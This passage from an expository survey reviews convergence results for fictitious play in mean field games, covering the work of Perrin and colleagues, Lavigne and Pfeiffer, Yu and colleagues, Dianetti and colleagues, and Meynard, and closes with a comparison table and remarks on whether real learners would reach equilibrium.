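In *Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games*, Perrin, Perolat and colleagues (2020) don't require the game to have a potential. They study games with finitely many states, actions and time steps. A player's reward is the sum of two terms, one depending on the player's state and action, and the other, $\bar r(x,\mu)$, on the state and the crowd. They assume that $\bar r$ is monotone. They treat learning time *t* as continuous, as though each round made only a tiny change.

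Let *φ* be the exploitability of the average policy, and let $\bar\mu_n$ be the average crowd at step *n* of the game. A best response is already optimal, so small changes in it don't affect its payoff to first order. Differentiating *φ* then leaves

$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt}=-\frac{\varphi}{t}+t\sum_n\sum_x\frac{d\bar\mu_n(x)}{dt}\,\frac{d\bar r(x,\bar\mu_n)}{dt}$$

In this formula, *n* is time in the game and *t* is learning time. The double sum is zero or negative because payoffs are monotone, so *φ* falls at least as fast as 1/*t*. The argument is the same as for best-response dynamics in monotone games, with the population's path in place of a single belief.

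Perrin and colleagues conjecture that fictitious play in discrete rounds converges at a rate of 1/√*t* in monotone games. It converges more slowly than this in the symmetric zero-sum games of Wang and of Abernethy and colleagues, which contradicts the conjecture. One of these games becomes a mean field game if each player moves once, to a place that stands for an action, and earns what that action earns against the crowd's distribution over places. The monotonicity condition then holds with equality, and a crowd with a common belief makes the same choices as two players who use fictitious play and start alike.

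Perrin and colleagues tested the algorithm on two problems:

- **A crowd that flocks together.** There are 100 positions and 30 time steps, and the players start in two separate clusters. They pay for moving and for being far from the crowd's average. The clusters merged into one bell-shaped crowd, as the known solution predicts.
- **A beach with a bar.** There are 100 places arranged in a ring and 15 time steps. Players want to be near the bar but dislike crowds, with a penalty equal to the logarithm of the density. They start evenly spread and end up in a peak around the bar.

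In both problems, exploitability fell roughly as 1/*t* when the program calculated exact best responses from the rules of the game. It fell more slowly when the program learned best responses by trial and error, using Q-learning.

Only the beach problem tests the theorem, which assumes monotonicity. In the flocking problem, a place becomes *more* attractive as the crowd's average moves towards it, which is the opposite of monotone. The crowd's average also directly affects how players move, which is outside the theorem's assumptions too. The algorithm still does well on this problem, which suggests that it can work in cases the proof doesn't cover.

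Perrin and colleagues extend the theorem to common noise, shocks that hit everyone at once, such as a storm over the whole beach. Players then need a forecast of the crowd for every possible history of shocks. With two possible shocks at each of 15 steps, there are 32,768 histories.

### Faster averaging

Equal weights make fictitious play slow, because round 1,000 gets only a thousandth of the weight in the average. *Generalized conditional gradient and learning in potential mean field games* (Lavigne and Pfeiffer, 2022) shows that fictitious play can converge much faster with other weights when the game has a potential and is monotone. The potential is then convex, and fictitious play is a known method for minimising convex functions. Each step of that method replaces the interaction costs *F* and *G* by their tangents at the current guess, keeps the movement costs exact, finds the minimum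 of the resulting function, and moves part of the way there. The slopes of *F* and *G* are *f* and *g*, so finding this minimum is the same problem as finding a player's best response.

For games with individual shocks, Lavigne and Pfeiffer prove that if round *k* has weight *p*/(*k* + *p*), the gap between the potential and its minimum shrinks at least as fast as *k*^(−*p*). Ordinary fictitious play is the case *p* = 1. If a line search instead picks each weight, by trying several and keeping one that lowers the potential enough, the gap shrinks by at least a fixed percentage per round.

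Yu and colleagues obtain similar rates without a potential. If round *k* has weight $\delta_k$ and *φ* is again the exploitability, they show that

$$\varphi_k\le(1-\delta_k+c\,\delta_k^2)\,\varphi_{k-1},\qquad c=\frac{2L^2}{\lambda^2}$$

where *L* measures how strongly costs react to the crowd and *λ* how strongly convex the movement costs are. Moving towards the best response removes a fraction $\delta_k$ of the exploitability, and the $\delta_k^2$ term allows for the best response itself changing. If costs react three times as strongly to the crowd, *c* is nine times as large and the weights have to be much smaller.

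The following guarantees come from putting *c* = 2 into their bounds, as a percentage of the starting exploitability.

| Weight of round *k* | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(*k* + 1) | no guarantee | 14% |
| 3/(*k* + 3) | no guarantee | 2.3% |
| 1/4 | 29% | 0.0004% |

In the title of Yu and colleagues' paper, "general" means that the game needn't have a potential. The main theorem still requires monotone running costs, individual shocks and a final cost that doesn't depend on the crowd, though the running costs may violate monotonicity by less than half of a positive constant *λ*. The theorem also assumes that the same *λ* works for every round, which is a condition on the sequence the algorithm produces and is hard to check beforehand.

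With a fixed weight, older rounds count less and less. In the small game, a fixed weight of 1/4 reduces exploitability to about 0.004 after 20 more rounds, compared with 0.14 for equal weights. With a fixed weight above 2/3, the guess swings more and more widely. Fixed weights can work here because the best response changes gradually with the guess. In the radio game with a shared belief, everyone would keep switching channels forever under fixed weights.

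To improve the method in practice, Yu and colleagues suggest a line search that uses exploitability, so it doesn't need a potential. They also suggest solving the game on a coarse grid first and using the result as the starting guess on a finer one, which carries information between the start and the end of the game more quickly.

Grids become impractical when the state has many dimensions, and sometimes the formula for how actions change the state is unknown. Programs then have to learn approximate best responses from simulated play. *On the Convergence of Model Free Learning in Mean Field Games* (2019) measures how much the population loses in each round by using an approximate best response, and analyses how these errors carry over into later rounds. *Solving Continuous Mean Field Games* (2025) uses deep reinforcement learning to compute the best response, and trains one neural network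 to imitate the average of all past policies and another to reproduce the average density at each time.

### Deciding when to stop

In some games, a player's only decision is when to stop, such as when to withdraw money from a bank. A small change in the forecast can then make many people stop at once. In *Entropy Regularization in Mean-Field Games of Optimal Stopping*, Dianetti, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2025) let players choose a probability of having stopped by each time, and add a bonus for randomness similar to the one that produces the logit rule. They prove that fictitious play converges in two cases, but give no rate.

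If payoffs are monotone, fictitious play converges to the unique equilibrium of the game with the bonus. As the bonus shrinks to zero, this equilibrium approaches an equilibrium of the original game.

In bank runs, by contrast, people want to stay if others stay. There may be several equilibria, and the starting guess determines which one the algorithm finds. Play converges to the equilibrium with the earliest stopping if the guess is that everyone stops immediately, and to the one with the latest stopping if the guess is that everyone stays to the end. From either guess, the forecasts move in only one direction, so they can't overshoot. The same argument works for undamped repetition, so averaging isn't needed here.

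### Averaging plans instead of crowds

In *Learning Controls in Mean Field Games* (Meynard, 2026), players average past controls (the velocities chosen at each moment) instead of past crowds, then compute the crowd path that the average control would produce. In the small game, the controls 1, −2 and 1 average to zero, so by round three players forecast that nobody moves, which is the exact equilibrium. Averaging crowds still leaves a mixture of people moving left and right.

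Meynard proves, without a convergence rate, that the gap between the average control and the best response tends to zero in potential games, even if payoffs aren't monotone. The averaging weights must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, as the weights 1/*n* do. The theorem allows common noise, doesn't require individual shocks, and covers costs that depend on other players' controls as well as their positions. With common noise, the limit points are equilibria only in a weaker sense, in which the crowd's behaviour may involve extra randomness.

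The main restriction is that a player's cost must be convex in the player's own position and control. Meynard couldn't remove the condition on position in general and leaves open whether this learning rule needs it. A simple example suggests that it does, at least without individual shocks. Suppose everyone starts midway between two exits, each one unit away. Ending up in the middle costs 10, walking to an exit costs about 0.5, and people prefer the exit away from the crowd's average position. Best responses alternate between left and right, so their average approaches staying in the middle, which is the worst plan available. Averaging the crowd's distributions instead predicts that half the people go each way, which is an equilibrium.

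The table compares the assumptions and rates. It leaves out technical smoothness conditions.

| | Main assumptions | Proved rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo | Potential | None |
| Perrin and colleagues | Monotone, finitely many states, continuous learning time | 1/*t* |
| Lavigne and Pfeiffer | Potential and monotone, individual shocks | *k*^(−*p*), or geometric with line search |
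| Yu and colleagues | Monotone, individual shocks, uniformly convex movement costs | *k*^(−*α*) with weights *α*/(*k* + *α*), or geometric with a small fixed weight |
| Dianetti and colleagues | Optimal stopping with a bonus for randomness; monotone, or players prefer to stay when others do | None |
| Meynard | Potential, costs convex in position and control | None |

### From the algorithm to real learners

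If a computed path has almost no exploitability, people who expect it have almost nothing to gain by deviating, regardless of how the path was computed. This makes it a reasonable prediction for a population that has somehow come to expect it. Under suitable conditions, the corresponding plans are also nearly optimal in a large finite population.

Computing an equilibrium by fictitious play does not show that real people would find it. Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo say, as motivation, that players must learn the equilibrium because mean field games are too complicated for them to compute it. But their players still solve a difficult control problem exactly in every round. They also know the density of the crowd at every place and time in all previous rounds, whereas a real commuter knows only roughly how long the usual route took.

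The shared forecast is harmless in some games. Suppose each player in the small game sees the final position of only one random person per round and averages these observations. The best response is linear, so in a very large population the average forecast still goes 1, −0.5, 0. If the final positions of players with the same plan have a standard deviation of 1, their forecasts differ by about 0.1 after 100 rounds and their chosen velocities by about 0.2. When responses are nonlinear, as in the stag hunt, these differences also change the average, so the algorithm's path through learning time can be wrong.

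The number of rounds fictitious play takes to converge can't be used to estimate how many days commuters would need to reach equilibrium. It depends heavily on the weights, which a line search picks by comparing potentials or exploitabilities that no commuter could calculate. When there are several equilibria, as in the bank run, the result also depends on the programmer's starting guess. To predict how commuters learn, one would need data on what they notice and remember, and a density over both their positions and their forecasts, with separate variables for the time of morning and the day.
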